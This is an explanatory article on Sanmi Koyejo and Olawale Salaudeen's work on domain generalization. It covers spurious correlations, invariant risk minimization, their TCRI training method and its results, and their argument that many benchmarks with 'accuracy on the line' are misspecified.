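# Sanmi Koyejo and Olawale Salaudeen on domain generalization and its benchmarks

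## What is domain generalization, and what puzzle did Koyejo and Salaudeen take up?

Domain generalization is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from some settings so that it predicts well in a new setting that was not in its training data. Researchers call each setting, such as a hospital or a camera location, a domain, and each domain has its own distribution of data. The problem matters because developers rarely have data from every place where a model will run. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and Olawale Salaudeen, his former doctoral student, have published since 2021 on why models fail in new domains and whether the field's standard tests can detect the failure.

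Koyejo gives a medical example in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). In a 2019 study, researchers trained a model to recognize pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in medical images. Many of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. The model learned to use the tube as a cue. This shortcut works on other images from the same collection, because the tube and the disease go together there too. It fails on patients who haven't been diagnosed yet and so have no tube, and these are the patients for whom an automated reading would matter most. Koyejo says a model that relied on the tube would be "catastrophically wrong in some cases."

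Researchers track this kind of failure by measuring both in-distribution (ID) accuracy, on held-out data from the training domains, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, on data from a different domain. The link between the tube and the label (here, the diagnosis) is a spurious correlation, one that helps prediction in training but can weaken or reverse in another domain. The lung's appearance is a better candidate for a domain-general feature, one whose relation to the label stays the same in every domain under consideration.

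The word "spurious" can mislead because it often suggests a correlation with no causal link behind it, whereas a collapsed lung does lead doctors to insert a tube. For this reason, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid the word when the label causes the feature. Here, "spurious" has the meaning used by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, where a correlation is spurious if there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past.

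Ordinary training, known technically as empirical risk minimization (ERM), does not make this distinction. The developer pools the examples from all the training domains and picks the predictor $f$ with the lowest average error, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$, where $\ell$ measures the error on one example. This favors any feature that lowers the average, whether or not it still helps prediction in another domain.

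Arjovsky and colleagues built a small dataset, Colored MNIST, to show how badly this can go. They gave each image of a handwritten digit a label of 0 (for digits 0 to 4) or 1 (for 5 to 9), then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model using only the digit's shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They also colored each image red or green. The color matched the label in 80% of the images in one training domain and 90% in the other, which made it a better clue than shape during training, but it matched in only 10% of the images in the test domain.

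| Model | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ERM model did far worse than a coin toss in the test domain, and the model that never saw color lost almost nothing.

### Invariant risk minimization

The second row of the table belongs to the remedy that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the training domains separate and searches for a representation of the data, $\Phi$, on top of which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible one in every training domain at once. With $R^e$ for the average error in domain $e$, the problem is

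$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training domain } e.$$

"Invariant Risk Minimization" illustrates the constraint with a toy case. Suppose that $X_1$ causes $Y$, that $Y$ causes $X_2$, and that the variance $\sigma^2$ of the noise in $Y$ differs between domains. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every domain. A regression on both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 10/11 in a domain where the variance is 10 and 20/21 where it is 20. No single set of weights is best in both domains, so a representation that passes both variables through unchanged violates the constraint, while one that keeps only $X_1$ satisfies it. The exact problem is hard to solve, so in practice IRM adds to the ERM objective a penalty that grows as the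 classifier departs from the optimum in any of the domains.

IRM can only check for invariance across its training domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues studied data that combine invariant features with $d_e$ dimensions of features whose link to the label varies by domain. In the linear case, they proved that IRM recovers the predictor that uses only the invariant features if it has more than $d_e$ training domains, but that with $d_e$ or fewer, its optimum relies on the varying features. A predictor can use the varying features and still satisfy IRM's constraint if some weighted combination of them has the same best coefficient in every training domain. Each domain imposes one equation on the $d_e$ weights, so with $d_e$ or fewer domains such a combination generally exists. It looks invariant and lowers the training error, but its link to the label may not hold in a new domain.

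Images plausibly have far more varying features than any dataset has domains. The nonlinear case is worse, because Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that agrees with the ideal one on nearly all the training data but becomes the ERM predictor on test domains far enough from the training ones. Arjovsky and colleagues had called their own linear guarantee pessimistic, since the number of domains it requires grows with the size of the representation, though two domains were enough in many of their experiments. Salaudeen and Koyejo started from this gap in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) and added another independence condition to IRM's.

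### Two findings that did not fit

By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty algorithms for domain generalization, but had tested them on different datasets and chosen their settings in different ways. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a testbed called DomainBed and compared nine of the algorithms, including ERM and IRM, using the same procedure on seven image datasets. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all domains but one, measured accuracy on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. They tried 20 random draws of settings for each algorithm and ran the whole study three times, for a total of 45,900 trained networks.

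ERM averaged 67.0% across the seven datasets when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The best of the specialized methods, CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of features across domains, reached 67.2%. IRM reached 66.0%. No method beat the ERM average by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed ERM's strength to a larger network, heavy data augmentation and careful tuning, and said that other methods might still gain from the same treatment.

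Colored MNIST is the exception. When settings were chosen on the training domains, all nine algorithms scored about 52% on it. This is an average over hiding each of the three domains in turn, and color misleads badly in only one of them. When settings were chosen on data from the test domain, which a real user would not have, IRM rose to 70.2% and ERM only to 58.5%. A model that ignores color is less accurate in the training domains, so choosing models by that accuracy tends to discard it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also noted that in the other six datasets, unlike Colored MNIST, a change of domain alters the images but probably carries no information about how images map to labels. They asked whether the field was using the right datasets.

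Others soon reported the same contrast. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes a second large benchmark, on which neither IRM nor a version of CORAL improved on ERM for any dataset. The paper compares these poor results on real data with the strong results on Colored MNIST, a contrived dataset.

The other finding, about ERM models themselves, came from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021). In *Accuracy on the Line*, they trained models on one distribution and tested each on held-out data from that distribution and on data from a shifted one. The experiments covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted one accuracy against the other, on axes that stretch the scale near 0% and 100% (the probit transform). On many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a rising straight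 line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested on a later re-creation of its test set, the line accounted for 99.5% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.995$). For 162 models of satellite images, tested on later years and scored on the worst-performing region of the world, the figure was 98.4%. OOD accuracy was usually lower than ID accuracy but could be predicted from it. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line and rarely off it.

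Miller and colleagues reported exceptions to the pattern. One was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the model must detect breast cancer in slides from a hospital not included in the training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance on this task, to 95%. Camelyon17 is the closest of the study's datasets to Koyejo's X-ray example.

Miller and colleagues also offered a simple model of why lines appear. Take two classes of data with Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions, and let the shift rescale the class means by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, with an extra push in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction, they proved that

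$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is now the probit transform, and that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. In many dimensions a random push almost always misses whatever the classifier relies on. The line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction instead. A spurious correlation that reverses looks more like the adversary's push than the random one, since it strikes at features that training taught the models to use.

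Many readers understandably took these results as good news. The plots sloped upward, but if models commonly exploited shortcuts that fail elsewhere, the models that exploited them most should have gained ID accuracy and lost OOD accuracy, making the plots slope downward or scatter. Methods designed to remove shortcuts should also have beaten ERM, and they did not. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that researchers commonly read the line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Baek, Jiang and colleagues, who extended the work of Miller and colleagues, called the line a useful tool for model selection, because the model with better ID accuracy is likely to have better OOD accuracy too. Miller and colleagues had been more cautious, arguing that the field should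 not work only on ID performance because some shifts show no line.

### The joint work

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, with Koyejo as senior author, take up this puzzle. In theory, spurious correlations should hurt out-of-distribution accuracy, yet on many popular benchmarks empirical risk minimization does best and in-distribution gains carry over out of distribution. They argue that the benchmarks are at fault, because many contain no shift that would make a model less accurate for relying on a spurious correlation.

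Koyejo is an assistant professor at Stanford and leads the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research lab. Salaudeen earned his doctorate at the University of Illinois with Koyejo as his adviser. He moved to Stanford as a visiting student in 2022, defended his dissertation on spurious correlations in 2024, and then became a postdoctoral researcher at MIT.

Koyejo and Salaudeen worked on a method before they studied benchmarks. In a 2021 NeurIPS workshop paper, *Exploiting Causal Chains for Domain Generalization*, they proposed the independence condition behind TCRI for data in which causes lead to the label and the label leads to effects, and showed one setting where it beat both ERM and IRM. The TCRI preprint followed in December 2022, and a conference paper, *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, appeared at AISTATS in 2024. Later that year they turned to benchmarks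 in a NeurIPS workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, which links a benchmark's usefulness to whether its non-causal correlations reverse, or weaken enough, outside the training data. Their full critique of benchmarks went online on March 31, 2025. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that August, and it was accepted to the journal track of the ICLR 2026 conference.

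## How does their training method try to remove spurious features, and does it work?

With few training domains, a spurious feature can pass IRM's invariance test. In *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (2024), Salaudeen and Koyejo look for a second test in the causal structure of the data. Their method, target conditioned representation independence (TCRI), trains a network to split what it extracts from each input into two parts, one domain-general and one spurious, that are unrelated once the label is known. The network then predicts from the domain-general part alone.

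### Three causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. These graphs have five elements: the domain $e$, the label $Y$, the domain-general features $Z_{dg}$, the spurious features $Z_{spu}$, and the input $X$, such as an image. The input is an invertible function of the two sets of features, so it contains all the information in both, but nobody observes either set separately. Both sets of features correlate with the label. The domain can't act on the label directly, because the label would then depend on the domain no matter which features a model used. Salaudeen and Koyejo argue that three graphs cover the remaining possibilities.

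In the causal graph, $Z_{dg}$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $Z_{spu}$. In their example, vaccination rates affect the spread of a disease, and the spread affects how many people wear masks. In the anticausal graph, the label causes both sets of features, as an illness causes symptoms. In the X-ray example, a collapsed lung changes how the lung looks and leads doctors to insert a tube. In the fully informative graph, $Z_{dg}$ causes both $Y$ and $Z_{spu}$. For instance, the severity of a patient's illness affects both the chance of readmission to hospital and the length of the first stay, so the length of stay predicts readmission without causing it.

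The fully informative graph is the "easy" case, in which ERM is enough. Once a model has the severity of the illness, the length of stay adds nothing, so with enough data, a linear regression on both would give length of stay a weight of zero. For classification, Salaudeen and Koyejo borrow an argument from Ahuja and colleagues. Suppose the correct classifier's scores are always at least $c$ from the decision boundary and the spurious features never exceed $B$ in size. A weight of at most $c/(2B)$ on those features then changes the score by at most $c/2$, too little to change any decision. The bound $B$ must also hold in the new domain, which is why Salaudeen and Koyejo assume bounded variables. The argument shows that a small spurious weight is harmless, but not that ERM will keep the weight small.

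The causal and anticausal graphs are "hard". In both, the spurious features are effects of the label and carry information about it that $Z_{dg}$ lacks, so ERM relies on them.

### The independence condition

All three graphs share the property behind IRM: given $Z_{dg}$, the label does not depend on the domain. The two hard graphs also share the TCRI condition,

$$Z_{dg} \perp Z_{spu} \mid Y, e,$$

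which means that within one domain, and among examples with the same label, the two sets of features tell nothing about each other. In the X-ray case, among patients with a collapsed lung at one hospital, the look of the lung should not predict whether there is a tube. This is a substantial assumption. It fails if doctors insert tubes mainly when the collapse is large.

An example from their 2022 preprint shows what the TCRI condition adds to IRM's. The label depends on whether a point $(z_1, z_2)$ lies inside a circle. If only $z_1$ shifts between the training domains, a representation that keeps $z_1$ and drops $z_2$ looks invariant but fails in a new domain where $z_2$ shifts. The TCRI condition prevents this omission because the coordinates are dependent once the label is fixed. Among points inside the circle, one with $z_1$ near the edge must have $z_2$ near zero. Putting $z_1$ in one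 part of the representation and $z_2$ in the other would therefore violate the condition, so both causes have to go into the same part.

A network could also satisfy the condition trivially, by leaving one part blank. To prevent this, Salaudeen and Koyejo add the total information criterion. The functions $\Phi_{dg}$ and $\Phi_{spu}$ extract the two parts. The criterion holds if some linear map recovers both $Z_{dg}$ and $Z_{spu}$ from the two parts together, in every training domain.

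Their main theoretical result, Proposition 4.5, joins the two requirements. It assumes that linear versions of the graphs generate all the data, in training and test domains alike, and that the independences in the data are exactly those that the graph implies. It also assumes that both parts correlate with the label and that the total information criterion holds. Then

$$\Phi_{dg}(X) = Z_{dg} \iff \Phi_{dg}(X) \perp \Phi_{spu}(X) \mid Y \ \text{ in every domain.}$$

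In the hard graphs, $Z_{dg}$ and $Z_{spu}$ are connected only through the label, the domain and $X$. Since $X$ creates no dependence unless one conditions on it, fixing the label and the domain makes $Z_{dg}$ and $Z_{spu}$ independent. Conversely, Salaudeen and Koyejo argue by contradiction that any other split would leave the two parts dependent.

That second argument has a gap. Independence is symmetric, so the condition still holds if the parts are swapped, so that $\Phi_{dg}$ extracts all of $Z_{spu}$ and $\Phi_{spu}$ extracts $Z_{dg}$. The published proof covers the case where $\Phi_{dg}$ extracts some of the spurious features and leaves the rest, but not this swap. In 2022 Salaudeen and Koyejo had proved a weaker result, that the TCRI condition gathers all the domain-general features into one part and IRM's invariance condition then keeps spurious features out of it. They warned that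 the method could still confuse the two parts if the spurious features happened to give an invariant predictor.

### The training objective

The network first turns an input into general-purpose features, and two linear layers then produce $\Phi_{dg}$ and $\Phi_{spu}$. A shared predictor $\theta_c$ sees only $\Phi_{dg}$. Each training domain also has its own predictor $\theta_e$, which sees both parts, written together as $\Phi$. With $E$ training domains and $R^e$ for the average error in domain $e$, training minimizes

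$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\theta_c \circ \Phi_{dg}) + R^e(\theta_e \circ \Phi) + \beta\, L_{\text{TCRI}}(\Phi_{dg}, \Phi_{spu})\Big].$$

The first term is the error of the shared predictor. The second is a proxy for the total information criterion. A domain's own predictor does best when it has every useful feature, including the spurious ones that work in that domain, so the two parts together have to retain them all. The third term penalizes dependence between the parts, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At test time, only $\Phi_{dg}$ and the shared predictor are used.

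For the penalty, Salaudeen and Koyejo use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that also picks up nonlinear relations. They compute it separately for each label and take the average. For the $n_k$ examples with label $k$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n_k^2}\operatorname{tr}\big(K_{dg}\, H\, K_{spu}\, H\big),$$

where the entry of $K_{dg}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ scores how similar examples $i$ and $j$ are in $\Phi_{dg}$, $K_{spu}$ does the same for $\Phi_{spu}$, and $H$ centers the scores. The result is large if examples that are alike in one part tend to be alike in the other. Because the method needs no separate measurement of the spurious features, it applies where earlier methods that penalized dependence on a known spurious attribute do not.

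The 2022 version had a fourth term, an IRM penalty on the shared predictor. The 2024 version drops it, so only the shared predictor's error distinguishes the domain-general part of the representation from the domain-specific part.

### A simulation with known answers

Salaudeen and Koyejo first tried the method on simulated data from the causal graph with one feature of each kind:

$$Z_{dg} \sim N(0, \sigma_e^2), \qquad Y = Z_{dg} + u, \qquad Z_{spu} = Y + v,$$

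where $u$ has standard deviation 0.25 in every domain and $v$ has standard deviation $\sigma_e$, which is 0.1 in one training domain and 0.2 in the other. The ideal predictor gives $Z_{dg}$ a weight of 1 and $Z_{spu}$ a weight of 0.

ERM's weights follow from the variances. The difference $Z_{spu} - Z_{dg}$ equals $u + v$, so the spurious feature gives a noisy reading of $u$, the part of the label that $Z_{dg}$ can't predict. The variance of $u$ is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, and the variance of $v$ averages $(0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025$ over the two domains. The best weight on the reading is

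$$\frac{0.0625}{0.0625 + 0.025} \approx 0.71,$$

which leaves 0.29 for $Z_{dg}$. These are the weights that Salaudeen and Koyejo report for ERM, and IRM came out almost the same, at 0.28 and 0.71. TCRI, with a covariance penalty in place of HSIC, gave 1.01 to $Z_{dg}$ and 0.06 to $Z_{spu}$.

They report the weights but not the resulting errors, which are easy to calculate. ERM's error on an example is $0.286u - 0.714v$. In the training domains, its mean squared error is about 0.018, compared with 0.0625 for the domain-general predictor, which uses $Z_{dg}$ alone. In a new domain where $\sigma_e = 1$, ERM's mean squared error rises to $0.286^2 \times 0.0625 + 0.714^2 \times 1 \approx 0.52$, while the domain-general predictor's stays at 0.0625. TCRI's reported weights would give about 0.064 there.

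By the same formula, the two predictors are equally good at a noise level of about 0.34, which is well above any in the training data. ERM is the better choice in any new domain with less noise than that. Salaudeen and Koyejo conceded in 2022 that ERM can be the better choice, describing TCRI as "very conservative" and recommending it only where the new domains may differ enough from the old ones.

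The simulation also shows how large the gap in the proof is. If the two parts trade places, the shared predictor uses only $Z_{spu}$ and has an average squared error of about 0.019 in training, against 0.0625 for the intended solution. The other two terms of the objective are the same either way, so the intended solution does not minimize the 2024 objective on these data. TCRI still found it, so something outside the written objective probably helped, perhaps the starting point of the optimization.

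### Results on images

The main experiments use three image datasets. In each, Salaudeen and Koyejo hold out one domain at a time for testing, as in DomainBed. They report both average accuracy and worst-case accuracy, the accuracy on the test domain where a method does worst, because the average can rise even when accuracy on one domain does not.

The first is Colored MNIST, with its 90% domain, its 80% domain and the reversed domain, where color matches only 10% of the labels.

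Salaudeen and Koyejo built Spurious PACS from PACS, a dataset of 9,991 images introduced in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017). PACS shows seven kinds of object in four styles (photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches). They grouped the seven kinds under two labels, "urban" (dog, guitar, house, person) and "non-urban" (elephant, giraffe, horse), and dropped the sketches. In the first domain, all the urban images are cartoons and all the non-urban ones are paintings. In the second, the styles are swapped, and the third contains only photos. A model that learns to predict the label from the style in one of the first two domains will be wrong in the other.

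Terra Incognita contains pictures of wild animals taken by cameras at four places in the American Southwest. Nobody deliberately added a shortcut to it, and Salaudeen and Koyejo assign it to the easy graph.

| Dataset | ERM, average | ERM, worst case | TCRI, average | TCRI, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.6% | 10.0% | 59.6% | 45.1% |
| Spurious PACS | 57.2% | 31.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% |
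| Terra Incognita | 44.2% | 35.1% | 49.2% | 40.4% |

TCRI also had the highest average and worst-case scores of the nine methods in this comparison. On Terra Incognita, though, its worst-case score was only half a point higher than that of GroupDRO, a method that concentrates on the training group with the highest error.

On Colored MNIST, ERM's 10.0% is what a model would score by looking at color alone. TCRI scores 4 to 8 points lower than ERM in the two domains where color predicts the label well, and 35 points higher in the one where color misleads. But its worst-case score of 45.1%, with an uncertainty of 6.7 points, is below the 50% expected from guessing and far below the 75% ceiling. When Salaudeen and Koyejo removed the total information term, the average fell to 51.8% and the worst case to 27.7%, with uncertainties of 5.9 and 8.9 points. The term seems to help, though these runs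 varied too much to say by how much.

In the Colored MNIST test with the 90% domain hidden, the separate predictor for the 80% domain scored 79.9% on held-out images from that domain, and the one for the reversed domain scored 20.1% on the same images. Those are the scores of color alone, so the spurious part had captured color. The shared predictor scored between 68.5% and 69.0% in all three domains, which suggests that it ignored color. It did not ignore color when the reversed domain was hidden, although Salaudeen and Koyejo draw that conclusion in general. In that case it scored 65.6% and 63.4% in the training domains and 44.1% in the hidden one, a drop that a model using only shape would not show. Color has the same relationship to the label in both of those training domains and predicts the label better than shape does, so the objective does little to push color into the spurious part.

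The Spurious PACS result is less certain than its small error bars suggest. TCRI scored 62.8%, 62.3% and 65.0% in the three domains, while ERM scored 31.2%, 42.8% and 97.6%. TCRI did better on the first two domains but more than 30 points worse on the third, ordinary photos. Two other methods, IRM and a variant of it, also scored exactly 62.8% on the first domain when tuned on test data. The scores would match if all these models gave nearly every image the more common label and 62.8% of the images had that label. Salaudeen and Koyejo don't report the label shares, so this remains a suspicion. The 2024 paper lists TCRI's three scores under HSIC, but in the 2022 version Salaudeen and Koyejo listed the same scores under a covariance penalty and gave TCRI with HSIC an average of only 52.0% and a worst case of 35.1%.

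### Choosing among trained models

Every method here has settings to choose, and they can affect the results more than the choice of method does. For TCRI, Salaudeen and Koyejo drew $\beta$ at random between 0.1 and 100,000. They trained models with 25 combinations of settings on Colored MNIST and five on each of the other datasets, then had to pick one combination without looking at the test domain.

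Selecting models by validation accuracy on the training domains favors spurious features in the hard cases, as it did for Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz on Colored MNIST. For TCRI on the two hard datasets, Salaudeen and Koyejo instead picked the model whose two parts were least dependent on each other in held-out training data. They chose the baselines' settings by validation accuracy, so the first table compares two selection rules as well as two training methods.

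In their appendix, Koyejo and Salaudeen remove this difference by tuning every method on held-out data from the test domain, which shows how well each method can do. In the table, VREx penalizes differences in error between training domains, and IB-ERM and IB-IRM add an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation keeps. Each cell gives the average, then the worst case.

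| Method | Colored MNIST | Spurious PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.8 / 28.3 | 59.2 / 38.4 | 52.9 / 42.0 |
| IRM | 68.9 / 62.0 | 67.5 / 53.9 | 42.6 / 30.8 |
| GroupDRO | 61.1 / 37.6 | 61.8 / 40.0 | 50.7 / 42.7 |
| VREx | 68.0 / 59.4 | 62.8 / 38.7 | 43.2 / 34.9 |
| IB-ERM | 65.0 / 50.6 | 67.3 / 53.1 | 49.0 / 39.9 |
| IB-IRM | 68.4 / 58.5 | 69.0 / 62.3 | 32.8 / 20.4 |
| TCRI | 70.4 / 65.7 | 69.5 / 62.3 | 51.2 / 43.0 |

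(The paper's text gives TCRI's average on Colored MNIST as 70.0%. Its summary table also lists ERM's worst case there as 38.4%, but the results by domain give 28.3%.)

TCRI still does best on Colored MNIST, but by a much smaller margin. IRM's worst-case accuracy rises from 9.9% to 62.0% (±4.9 points), so most of TCRI's 35-point lead over IRM came from how Salaudeen and Koyejo chose the models. On Spurious PACS, TCRI ties with IB-IRM in worst-case accuracy. On Terra Incognita, ERM has a higher average accuracy than TCRI, as expected if ERM is enough for the easy graph.

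The selection rule has some value because it needs no data from the test domain, but it can choose settings that perform much worse than the best ones. TCRI's worst-case accuracy on Colored MNIST is 65.7% with the best settings and 45.1% with those chosen by the rule. A user also has to know whether the problem is easy or hard before choosing which rule to apply. Salaudeen and Koyejo call model selection under distribution shift an important open problem.

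Other researchers have recently tried to remove the need to know the graph. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) argue that different causal structures call for incompatible independence conditions, and that enforcing the wrong one makes a model discard useful information. Their method considers three candidate structures, which differ somewhat from the three graphs above. It uses HSIC to measure how badly a representation violates each structure's condition, and gradually shifts weight toward the condition that the representation can meet while still predicting well. They report that on Colored MNIST it beat methods that use a fixed condition. The method doesn't require knowing the graph, but it does require training domains that differ in several distinct ways.

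### Why they tested where ERM fails

Salaudeen and Koyejo wanted to test TCRI on datasets where ERM clearly fails, the spurious features do not carry over between domains, and a better method could outperform ERM. They therefore did not run it on all of DomainBed, where ERM had matched the specialized methods.

An experiment in their appendix explains the choice. They added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST and measured accuracy in the reversed domain, again tuning on test data. When color matched the label in 70% of the added domain's images, color predicted the label in the same direction in every training domain, and ERM scored 16.3% while TCRI scored 49.9%. When color matched in only 20% of the added domain's images, the training data included a reversal. ERM rose to 52.6% and TCRI to 65.4%, but GroupDRO beat both with 71.4%. With that reversal, a mixture of the training domains can resemble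 a domain where color misleads, so in theory a method that doesn't use causal structure can learn to ignore color.

These two situations are easy to tell apart when the experimenters have colored the digits themselves, but hard to tell apart in an ordinary dataset. The main sign that Salaudeen and Koyejo could find was that ERM and the specialized methods score about the same when the training domains already cover the shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had seen equally close scores on the standard benchmarks. Those scores might reflect the choice of domains rather than any weakness in the methods. Later in 2024, Salaudeen and Koyejo began to study the benchmarks themselves.

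## When does a benchmark test robustness to spurious correlations, and which ones do?

Salaudeen and Koyejo came to benchmarks through causal representation learning, which tries to recover the causes behind raw data such as images. Researchers can't observe those causes directly, so they can't check a learned representation against them. Accuracy in new domains looks like a usable substitute, because causal relations should hold even when other correlations break. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, which they wrote with Nicole Chiou, gives one condition under which the substitute is reliable: outside the training data, the non-causal correlations must reverse or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

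In 2025 Salaudeen and colleagues widened the question to any benchmark that claims to test robustness to spurious correlations.

### Well-specified and misspecified splits

Their criterion compares two ideal predictors. One, $f_{\text{ID}}$, is the best possible predictor for the training distribution and may use any feature. The other, $f_{\text{dg}}$, is the best predictor that uses only domain-general features. A split into training and test domains is well-specified if

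$$\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f_{\text{ID}}) < \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f_{\text{dg}}),$$

and misspecified otherwise. On a misspecified split, a method that removes every spurious feature can at best tie with ideal ordinary training, and it may well lose.

The theory assumes that both kinds of feature are informative about the label and that neither makes the other redundant. If the spurious feature carried no information in training, using it would not improve $f_{\text{ID}}$. If it added no information beyond the domain-general features, the two predictors would coincide. The second case is the "easy" graph from the work on TCRI, and Salaudeen and Koyejo had assigned Terra Incognita to it. If that assignment was right, Terra Incognita can't be well-specified, and the removal of a harmful shortcut can't explain TCRI's gains there.

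An experiment in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests how redundancy affects ERM. On a version of Colored MNIST, ERM scored 13 points below a grayscale model with 500 training examples (69% against 82%) but only 3 points below it with 2,000 (90% against 93%). One likely reason is that color adds little once a model can predict the label this well from shape. In the original dataset, shape alone can't determine the label, so color stays useful however much training data there is.

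### A toy case with shape and color

A simplified version of Colored MNIST, which does not come from the paper, shows when a split is well-specified. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain. Color does so 90% of the time in training and a fraction $q$ of the time in the test domain, and the two make their errors independently. When shape and color disagree in training, color is more likely to be right, so the best training predictor always follows color. Its accuracy in the test domain is $q$, while the shape predictor's is 0.75, so the split is well-specified only if $q$ is below 0.75.

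Now take a whole population of models, each of which follows color a fraction $w$ of the time and shape otherwise. Their accuracies are

$$\text{ID} = 0.75 + 0.15\,w, \qquad \text{OOD} = 0.75 + (q - 0.75)\,w,$$

so a plot of OOD against ID accuracy is a straight line with slope $(q - 0.75)/0.15$.

| Color's accuracy in the test domain, $q$ | Slope of OOD against ID accuracy | Split |
|---|---|---|
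| 0.9 | 1 | misspecified |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | misspecified |
| 0.75 | 0 | misspecified (a tie) |
| 0.6 | −1 | well-specified |
| 0.1 | −4.33 | well-specified |

At $q = 0.8$ the correlation is weaker, and every model that uses color loses accuracy in the new domain. Color still helps, and the models that use it most are the most accurate there. At $q = 0.6$ color still indicates the correct label more often than not, but a model would be more accurate if it ignored color. The slope changes sign at exactly the value of $q$ where the split becomes well-specified.

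The same arithmetic shows that whether a benchmark is well-specified depends on the split, not just the dataset. With the reversed domain of Colored MNIST hidden, color is right 85% of the time in training, so the best training predictor relies on color and fails on the hidden domain. With the 90% domain hidden, color is right only 45% of the time across the two remaining domains, if they are equally large, and with the 80% domain hidden it is right 50% of the time. In both cases the best predictor for the pooled data uses shape, so only one of the three standard splits is well-specified. ERM's scores in the TCRI experiments fit this account, since they imply an average of about 72% on the other two splits, close to the highest accuracy shape allows.

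A split that is misspecified under this definition can still reveal differences between training methods, although it doesn't show that ideal ordinary training would fail. When Salaudeen and Koyejo added a 20% domain to the training data, color's overall accuracy in training fell to about 63%. The best training predictor would therefore use shape, which makes the split misspecified. GroupDRO still beat ERM by a wide margin in the reversed domain. Real networks can rely on an easy feature such as color even when an ideal learner would not.

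### How far the correlation has to shift

The workshop paper gave one condition for identifying suitable datasets. The final version of the 2025 paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. Necessity matters for the critique because a benchmark that fails a merely sufficient condition might still be good for some other reason, so the failure wouldn't justify calling it misspecified.

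A second calculation, also separate from the paper, shows how large the shift must be when features are continuous. Let the label be $+1$ or $-1$. The domain-general feature equals the label times $g$, plus standard normal noise, and the spurious feature equals the label times $h$, plus independent noise of the same size. In the test domain only a fraction $k$ of the spurious feature's strength survives, so $h$ becomes $kh$. The best training predictor weights the two features by $g$ and $h$. With $\Phi$ here for the cumulative normal distribution, its test accuracy is

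$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g^2 + k h^2}{\sqrt{g^2 + h^2}}\right),$$

compared with $\Phi(g)$ for the predictor that uses the domain-general feature alone. The split is well-specified exactly when

$$k < \frac{g}{g + \sqrt{g^2 + h^2}}.$$

The right-hand side is always less than one half, so the spurious feature must lose more than half its strength before relying on it does any harm. With $g = h = 1$, the threshold is 0.41. The domain-general predictor then scores 84.1% everywhere, while the training predictor scores 92.1% in training, 87.1% when the spurious feature keeps 60% of its strength, and 82.1% when it keeps 30%. For a spurious feature three times as strong as the general one, the threshold falls to 0.24. Extra noise in the spurious feature can also make relying on it harmful, but with $g = h = 1$ and full strength, the noise must grow by more than 73%. A reversal, where $k$ is negative,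 is always enough. These are the two ways to meet the workshop paper's condition.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) cite the workshop paper and make the same point about the strength of the shift in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. In their simulation, an outcome depends on one causal feature and several non-causal ones, and a factor $s$ multiplies the contribution of the non-causal features. After training with $s = 1$, a regression on all the features performed best when $s$ was still 1 in the test data, and a regression on the causal feature alone performed best when $s$ was $-1$.

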